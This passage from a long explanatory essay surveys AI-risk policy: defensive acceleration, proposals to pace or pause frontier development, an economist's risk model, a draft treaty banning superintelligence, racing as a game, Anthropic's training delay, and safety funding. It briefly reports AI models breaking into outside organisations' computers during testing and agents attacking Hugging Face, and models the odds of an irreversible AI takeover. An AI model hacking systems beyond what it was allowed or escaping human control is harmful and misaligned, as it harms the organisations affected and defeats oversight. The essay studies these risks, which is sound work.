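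Ord points out that if speeding up all progress would be bad but speeding up some of it would be good, then speeding up the rest must be worse than speeding up all of it. He suggests that this might favor speeding up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying science and technology.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has popularized a more optimistic version. Fortune (2023) described his 10,000-word essay on the subject as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin says he is enthusiastic about technology in general but worries that superintelligent AI could bring doom or irreversible disempowerment. He proposes defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technology while favoring tools that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone do harm. He wants these tools to be decentralized and democratic,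 so that safety doesn't depend on trusting one powerful authority.

Computer security is a natural place to try this. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws on their own. As a stronger defense, engineers can prove mathematically that a program is free of certain flaws, using methods like those that verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If AI makes such proofs easier to produce, the mathematical skill that alarmed Yudkowsky could also make computers much harder to break into.

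An AI that finds software flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, since an attacker can exploit the same flaw that a program's owner would repair. Whether such a tool improves security depends largely on who gets it first and how quickly people install repairs. In 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' systems during testing, which showed how easily security work can turn into an attack.

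Biology has the same problem. In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often missed them. The study was defensive, but the researchers had to work out how to get past the screening before they could help the suppliers improve it, so they withheld some details from the public. Anthropic's restrictions on biological research in its latest models similarly limit who can use a dangerous ability, instead of trying to sort whole technologies into good and bad.

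Buterin's optimism also draws on problems such as smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, which people fixed after the damage had begun. But defenses against superintelligence might have to work the first time. A company that wanted to build them before superintelligence arrived would therefore need to know roughly how long it had, and a competitor could shorten that time.

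## Would slowing AI development reduce the danger?

A slowdown that covered every competitor would give people more time to build defenses. But slowing down makes AI safer only if researchers use the time to learn how to protect people from later, stronger models, and if whoever slows down doesn't hand the lead to a less careful rival. Nobody knows how far either condition holds, so people who agree that the danger is serious still disagree about whether to pace AI development, pause it, ban it or race to build it.

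In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They asked for the option to buy time later, not an immediate halt. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman added comments in support.

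### Four ways to slow the leading companies

About a week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposed rules that the US government could impose on American companies without waiting for other countries. Most of the rules concern compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that companies use to train and run AI. The table lists the four options, with difficulties that the forecasters themselves raise.

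| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to the most capable models | Companies use all their compute to serve customers. | People could still find ways to run models more cheaply, and companies could stockpile training data for later. |
| Reserve compute for other uses | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research. | Companies may keep their best code out of research that they have to publish. |
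| Use only older models for AI research | Models must have finished training at least nine months earlier. | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research. |
| Cap the risk | Each company may cause at most a 1% existential risk per month. | Outside assessors have to estimate the risk, and companies will put pressure on them. |

The publication rule is meant to make enforcement easier. Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from capability research because much of the work is both. If a company had to publish everything it did with the reserved compute, it would pay for any capability research itself but share the benefit with all its competitors.

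Requiring companies to do research with older models would slow them most if AI began improving itself quickly. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this would speed up AI's capabilities. If automated research turned out to add little speed, the rule would do little to hold companies back, so people who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly have less reason to oppose it.

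In August the forecasters thought a cap on risk was the best option if a government could carry it out competently. It would let companies move quickly while the danger was low and make them slow down as it rose. The forecasters admitted that a risk of 1 percent a month was "enormously high." By comparison, American aviation regulators allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. By December the group had decided that assessing risk in this way was the wrong way to pace AI for now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead favors capping the compute companies use for AI research.

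All four options would bind only American companies, so the US lead limits how long they can last. The AI Futures Project puts that lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer to catch up, about a year, if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. The US could therefore slow down alone for roughly a year at most without falling behind. An international agreement could allow a slowdown of years or even decades.

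Racing ahead might not protect American companies' lead over China. They can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so China could get superhuman AI soon after they built it. If the American companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, their lead might even grow.

To illustrate the cap on risk, the forecasters supposed that full-speed development carried a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They guessed that good regulation could lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. They offered these numbers as examples and called both highly uncertain.

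### What a year of safety research might buy

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model on those judgments in November 2026. It covers the 18 months in the forecasters' example between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Its figures measure the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, whether or not extinction follows.

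At full speed, companies in the model spend half their compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on customers. AI improves slowly for a year and then very fast, as better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. At any moment, the danger per month is

danger = (h + k × speed) × exp(−S)

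Here h is the state risk of running the current model, k × speed is the transition risk of building a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from a given model at a given speed.

Gan then asks how productive safety research would have to be for a year's delay to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, as in the forecasters' example. The answer is that each month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger:

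total danger at full speed: −log(1 − 0.75) = 1.386

total danger after a year's delay: 1.386 × exp(−12 × 0.0861) + 0.018 = 0.511

chance of catastrophe: 1 − exp(−0.511) = 40%

The 0.018 is the danger from running the existing model during the delay. It is small because models at the start of the period are much less dangerous than those at the end.

A regulator might want to promise both to keep the monthly danger under a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk from the final model would be 57 times the combined ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all compute devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take 17.2 months.

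The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus a year. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the forecasters' example implies, no policy can meet both the deadline and the ceiling, because 17.2 is 57 percent of 30. The ceiling is also less protective than it sounds, since danger that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would bring the total chance of catastrophe to 77 percent.

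In Gan's solution, companies spend a year putting all their compute into safety research and leave their models' capabilities unchanged. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so they end the year with four times as much. They can then follow the original development path a year late, using 12.5 percent of their compute for capability research instead of 50 percent and the rest for safety research until the final model is ready. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the example implies. Gan's results don't show whether another policy could succeed if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of that level.

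| Policy | Productivity of safety research, compared with the example | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of AI services over five years | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for a year, then put all spare compute into safety | 69% | 8% | 13% | 100% |
| The same | 100% | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare compute with customers | 100% | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

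The five-year losses look modest because AI services are worth much more at the end of that period than at the beginning. In the strictest version, customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling anyway, which is hard to believe when companies would be earning nothing from their models. The cheaper version in the last row is easier to imagine, but it leaves no room for error if safety research is less productive than expected.

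Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The 8.3 percent comes from a guess that the forecasters offered as an example, and Gan also assumed that their preferred regulation would amount to a twelve-month delay. The 8 percent chance of catastrophe is therefore not a forecast. To stay under the ceiling by slowing down, companies would have to fall 25 months behind schedule if research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. Both delays are far longer than the year that the US lead allows.

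### When a pause makes things worse

Slowing down can raise the risk if researchers learn nothing from the extra time, because it adds state risk, the risk that builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. In Gan's scenario, reserving compute for customers and safety would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do research with 21-month-old models would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

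A complete pause in which companies learn nothing can lower or raise the risk, depending on when it starts. A twelve-month pause at the beginning lowers the risk by 4.7 points because compute keeps growing while companies wait, so they later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk because the model that companies keep running during it is already too dangerous.

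The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that moving twice as fast makes the transition risk per month no more than twice as high. If companies skip tests in the rush after a pause, the added risk could cancel the gain. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an international agreement collapsed, compute that companies had held back from AI research could lead to very fast progress. The group has therefore proposed that countries be able to destroy one another's compute in that case.

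Bostrom recommended pausing briefly near the end of development, when researchers would have more capable systems to study. In Gan's main scenario, pausing early works best. If companies stop capability research for a year at the start and move its compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent, and starting the pause later never gives a lower risk. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and earlier findings go out of date. When productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to pause is month 9, but that still leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once.

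### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

A country that needed more than a year would need its rivals to stop too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for that purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the treaty to cover every country.

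Scher and colleagues argue for a ban on superintelligence because nobody knows how to align it, so regulators would have no safe version to license. Even a 10 percent chance of extinction, they argue, is far above the risk people accept from nuclear power or other dangerous industries. They concede that a ban is usually a poor way to deal with a dangerous technology, but they make an exception here because people couldn't recover from a mistake. They would keep the ban for decades if alignment research took that long.

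Under one proposal, the US and China would lead a coalition that limited the number of calculations companies could use to train a new model. Training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI.

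Since the countries don't trust one another, the treaty depends on verification. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies make them. Governments would track new chips as they left the factories and look for existing ones using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check that the chips in those facilities were running existing models and not training forbidden ones.

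Limits on chips wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same number of calculations. So the coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. Countries that refused to cooperate could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary.

Scher and colleagues list substantial drawbacks to their proposed treaty. The world would give up useful AI, the US would give up its lead, and industry and investors would lose money. Inspections could expose secrets. They believed the treaty would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but warned that progress could make it less effective. They acknowledged that governments lacked the will to sign it.

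Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has also called for a pause, and critics objected that enforcing one would require surveillance. The draft treaty's chip limit wouldn't affect anyone's laptop or phone, but officials enforcing its research bans could question scientists about their work. As algorithms improved, smaller collections of chips would become dangerous, so the coalition would have to lower the limit and inspect more people.

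The surveillance objection is therefore fairly weak against a short pause but much stronger against a ban lasting decades. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could open some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the current course is worse in this respect, and they list mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI.

Governments would also have to decide how long to pause AI development without knowing how long safety research will take. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, argues that pausing too briefly would do far more harm than pausing too long, because people can end an overlong pause but can't undo extinction. Even counting only people alive today, an unnecessary year of waiting would lose at most about 62 million lives, the number of people who die each year, while extinction would kill about 130 times as many.

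That is a strong argument for erring on the side of a longer pause, but not an endless one. Once another year of waiting lowers the risk by less than about 0.76 percentage points, it could lead to more deaths among people alive today than it prevents. Pausing too long could also become irreversible if governments made the ban permanent and humanity lost most of its prospects as a result.

### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

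Supporters of racing argue that the first country to control AGI could dominate all the others. They say that if a rival is going to build it anyway, slowing down only ensures that the rival wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." Supporters add that faster progress would bring AI's benefits sooner and give safety researchers more capable systems to study.

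In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the choice as a game between two countries. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for one of the countries.

| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After their objections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had raced.

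Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a race between the two countries because it leaves less time for safety research, laws and diplomacy. Testing a model for dangerous behavior is of little use if the race pushes a country to release the model even when it fails. They also worry about nuclear war. If AI could find a country's missile submarines, that country might no longer trust its ability to retaliate and might fire first in a crisis.

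A small lead in AI might not be enough to dominate anyone, which lowers the value of winning the race alone. The loser could steal the winner's model or attack its data centers. Very rapid progress would give the winner a larger lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the numbers matters. But even in the bottom row, racing is at least as good as refraining whatever the rival does, with payoffs of 3 versus 3 in one case and 1 versus 0 in the other. Their conclusion therefore depends on their claim that one country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race.

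Suppose the rival is certain to race if this country does, and otherwise races with probability q. Racing is then worth 1, and refraining is worth 3 × (1 − q). With these numbers, refraining is better if q is less than two thirds. A government that is sure China will race regardless would still have a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what it should do in that case, but they point out that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, a race between the two countries could be worth less than 0, and refraining would then be better for any q.

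They also denied in 2025 that a race was under way. Governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and another study had found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI. That evidence is more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

AI companies can end up in a race that none of them wants, as in the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors. A law that slowed them all down might then benefit the companies. This is an argument for regulation within a country, but no government can impose the same solution on both the US and China.

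Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that countries deter one another instead, by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Countries would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and use missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay superintelligence for a while, but they doubt deterrence would last, because developers will eventually need fewer of the large data centers that an enemy can hit. If data centers became too secure for covert sabotage or cyberattacks, only missiles would remain, and a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war. They prefer agreements with inspections and penalties, and note that the US and the Soviet Union managed to cooperate during the Cold War.

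### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September for pacing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, he argued, so even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

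If he is right, safety research has become much more productive, and a slowdown relies on productive safety research to reduce the danger. But he did not estimate how much danger a month of that research removes.

He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law made cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

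In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

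Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long it would take to make AI safe. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead allows. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

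Amodei also outlined a law under which companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wants to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

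The AI Futures Project estimates from its model that the 14-day training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so most of the work that leads to stronger models goes on. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and he expects the delay to matter more if companies keep it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

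Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to calculate how long the waiting periods would postpone superintelligence. They estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days. The delays are fairly short because companies can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals won't provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

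Gan's formula roughly estimates what such delays could be worth. The last column assumes that safety research is half as productive as in the forecasters' example.

| Measure | Delay | Chance of catastrophe | With half the productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75% | 75% |
| Anthropic's training delay | 2 to 3 days | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 71% | 73% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 62% | 69% |
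| A longer slowdown | 1 year | 40% | 57% |
| A longer slowdown | 2 years | 18% | 41% |

These figures probably overstate the benefit of the waiting periods, because they put the whole delay at the start, when models are least dangerous. They also assume that companies spend the usual 5 percent of their compute on safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. In Gan's model, more safety research makes every month of delay more valuable, so moving those researchers may well matter more than the six weeks.

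Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström wrote that slowing to 50 wasn't enough and that the driver had to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he decided that 50 was too generous and changed it to 85. The comparison leaves out other developers, who would keep going if Anthropic stopped alone. It works better as a criticism of the 60-to-90-day wait, because Amodei wants the law to impose that wait on every American company.

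## How much should be spent on prevention, and how much is spent?

Slowing AI makes it safer only if researchers use the extra time well, and their work needs funding. Even if future generations count for nothing, people alive today have enough at stake to justify spending far more on prevention than donors now give. How much more depends mostly on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which is what economists know least about.

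### Jones's formula

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that AI is coming and asks what share of income, s, people should give up to make it safer. If they care only about their own lives, they should spend until

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is the ratio of prevention spending to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. A life is usually valued at $10 million in the United States, which is about 180 years of average consumption at the 2023 level of about $56,000 a year.

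In Jones's cautious example, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, and spending 1 percent more lowers that risk by only a hundredth of a percent of itself:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

His full model supports higher spending. In the baseline, a 1 percent risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

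He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, for example if the baseline risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

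### Why 15.8 percent looks too high

The baseline result fails a simple check. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years would cost $134,000 per person. That spending would lower each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The trouble seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the spending lasts ten years. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 ten-year periods of consumption. If the spending in the cautious example also lasts ten years, the answer falls to 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $50 billion for the United States.

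The next table solves Jones's equation both ways, keeping his other baseline assumptions.

| Extinction risk within ten years | Yearly spending, Jones's units | Yearly spending, matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | Nothing |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46% | 23.2% |

With matching units, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent if one accepts Jacob Coxon's estimate of a 10 percent risk within a decade, and zero if the risk is below about 2.4 percent. The simulations have the same unit mismatch, so their 8.1 percent average is also too high.

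That doesn't refute the case for prevention, because the baseline uses very pessimistic assumptions about what money can achieve. On Jones's assumptions, the first $400 billion of spending, or about 1.4% of America's annual GDP of about $28 trillion, would cut the risk by only 0.005 percentage points.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones got the idea for his model from the pandemic. Covid-19 posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent to Americans, and the country gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a mortality risk over the next decade. At the same ratio, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade.

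Jones doesn't want to rely on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that Covid-19 deaths were plain to see and the cost of avoiding them was well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it's less clear what the spending would achieve. Staying home also protected the person who did it, while someone who pays for AI safety research gets the same protection as everyone who doesn't.

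Lashkari also suggests a comparison with climate change. The United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting it, so a rich democracy can sustain spending that much on a danger that is mostly in the future.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the method that American agencies use to decide whether a road safety rule is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a ten-year American program against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points:

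American lives saved, on average: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500

value at $7 million each: $1.27 trillion

value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years: $646 billion

The program passes even though Shulman and Thornley chose the government's lowest value for a life and its highest discount rate. With the standard value of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

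The weak point is the estimate that the program would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and to judge whether the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That seems plausible for the program as a whole, but most of the money would go to defenses against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring. They set aside at most $10 billion over the decade for AI. By their method, that spending would justify its cost if it prevented a catastrophe in one world in about 65,000.

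Shulman and Thornley assume that money removes about 20 times as much risk as in Jones's baseline. If prevention is that effective, optimal spending against a 1 percent risk under Jones's equation with matching units is 1.5 percent of GDP a year, or about $430 billion, but it falls to zero if prevention is only as effective as Jones assumes. A few good studies of what safety research achieves would therefore help this debate more than a better estimate of the value of life.

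Shulman and Thornley also explain why governments shouldn't base their budgets on the trillions of people who might live in the future. A government that counted all those lives in full might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilization. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for such measures, and voters would remove it from office.

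They argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis could survive elections and would reduce existential risk by almost as much. People who care about the distant future could still persuade voters to fund a few extras, such as refuges to help survivors rebuild. The political argument is convincing for a program costing $40 billion a year, but less so for the larger sums in Jones's table. Voters might also reject a government that spent 15.8 percent of GDP on AI safety, even for their own protection.

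### What complete safety would be worth

Growiec and Prettner get much larger sums because they ask what people would pay to remove the danger entirely. The planner in their model would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This result assumes logarithmic utility, a 3 percent discount rate and AI that brings 30 percent growth.

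On Growiec and Prettner's scale, a safe future is worth about 20.8, and multiplying consumption by e, or about 2.7, adds 1. A 10 percent chance of losing that future lowers its expected value by 2.08. Cutting consumption by 87.5 percent, to exp(−2.08) of its normal level, lowers it by the same amount. Growiec and Prettner put a very high value on being alive, but with the lower value from Jones's growth model, the equivalent cut is still about 80 percent.

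The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds, because at 30 percent growth people would be back to today's standard of living within seven years. But no government can buy a guarantee of safety. The 87.5 percent figure measures how much is at stake, and setting a budget also requires an estimate of how much risk the money would remove.

Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment in safety "colossal." Their evidence is that donors and others spent about $50 million to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that about 400 people worldwide worked on alignment in 2022. Both numbers have since grown a great deal.

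### What donors spend now

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grant-making platform, covers 13 funders and was last updated on November 1. Its figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Planned grants on catastrophic risks, mainly from AI |
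| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate that includes biosecurity, computer security and AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | An earlier target for the giving it directs |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The most it plans to give across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Money it plans to raise and commit |
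| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants from its main round, mostly on AI |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | A mixture of grants made and estimates |

The 2026 total is therefore partly a forecast, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. But spending is growing. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. It now spends about a tenth as much in a year as Shulman and Thornley proposed spending on AI over a decade.

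These totals leave out the budgets of government institutes and what AI companies spend on salaries and computing for their own safety teams. Some joint projects indicate the scale of this spending. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million, with money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities. In October the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years for work on AI agents' safety and security.

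By a rough count, 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, around 600 of them on technical research and the rest on subjects such as policy.

Lashkari put AI investment at about 1 percent of American GDP in 2025. That is roughly $280 billion, or about $500 for every dollar on Manifund's list that year. In 2026, Anthropic's stock market listing alone raised 44 times as much as all 13 funders expect to give. Even if governments and companies brought prevention spending to five times the philanthropic figure, the total would be less than a fifth of the $50 billion a year that Jones's cautious example implies for the United States after the correction.

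### Whether more money would help

Funders say they can't find good uses for their money fast enough. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. Its May 2026 recruitment post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and that without that hire the money usually goes unspent. The 13 funders on Manifund's list together have only about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety.

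A recruitment post can be expected to stress a shortage of staff. One commenter objected that five well-known groups, including METR and Apollo Research, could each absorb another $10 million immediately. The reply was that some groups want a wider range of donors, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting to be reviewed. The last reason supports the claim about staff, but the second means that Coefficient is waiting for better projects, and hiring more grantmakers wouldn't necessarily find them.

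Money is clearly scarce for small projects, even if large donors struggle to spend theirs. A funding round run under Manifund this year had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 got a grant.

Large donors have found some ways around the problem. Coefficient gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It also encourages groups it already supports to request bigger computing budgets and offer top researchers competitive salaries. These methods work for a few billion dollars, but spending $50 billion a year would require more than 300 new grants the size of Resolution's annually, and there aren't enough experienced people to lead that many organizations.

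More private money may be coming. The forum post *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, though only some of it would reach AI safety.

Prevention can use much more money if it isn't limited to research. Secure data centers and stockpiles of protective equipment cost a lot and don't depend on a small pool of alignment experts. Slowing AI development also counts as spending, because society gives up AI services in return for safety. Americans made a similar trade during the pandemic, when they gave up 4 percent of GDP, and they didn't need to train or hire thousands of epidemiologists first.

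### When safety money speeds up AI

Some prevention spending may increase the danger it is meant to reduce. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer to use, but it's also a better product, and its sales help pay for the next model. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, which makes it hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's recruitment post said the organization's old grant to OpenAI "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight."

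In Jones's formula, this side effect lowers effectiveness. Suppose 1 percent more safety spending directly cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level, but also speeds up AI enough to raise the risk by 0.004 percent. The net effectiveness is then 0.006 instead of 0.01, so the recommended budget falls by 40 percent. If the side effect is larger than the direct benefit, the recommended budget is zero.

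Safety work can also make models more capable, and the size of this side effect surely varies with the type of work. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon does little to make it more capable, whereas training it to complete long tasks without mistakes does a lot. Companies already have a commercial reason to pay for work that makes models more capable, so donors and governments will usually get more safety for their money by funding work like the weapons testing.

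It also matters who controls the money. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder on Manifund's list, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it profits when the company does. Coefficient Giving also invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its policy grants don't depend on the companies' success. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would make capability research more expensive, which could partly offset the speedup from safety research.

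## Has technical safety research made real progress?

Money for safety research buys protection only if the research works. It has made real progress on current models, but there is much less evidence that this progress will keep up with stronger ones. By late 2026, researchers could train some dangerous habits out of an AI model, translate part of its internal activity into English, and use AI to prove that programs are free of certain flaws. In the same year, while companies were testing their models, some of the strongest broke into real organizations' computers.

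### Telling safety apart from ability

More capable models often score higher on safety tests, perhaps only because they know more. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, and introduces a way to check for it.

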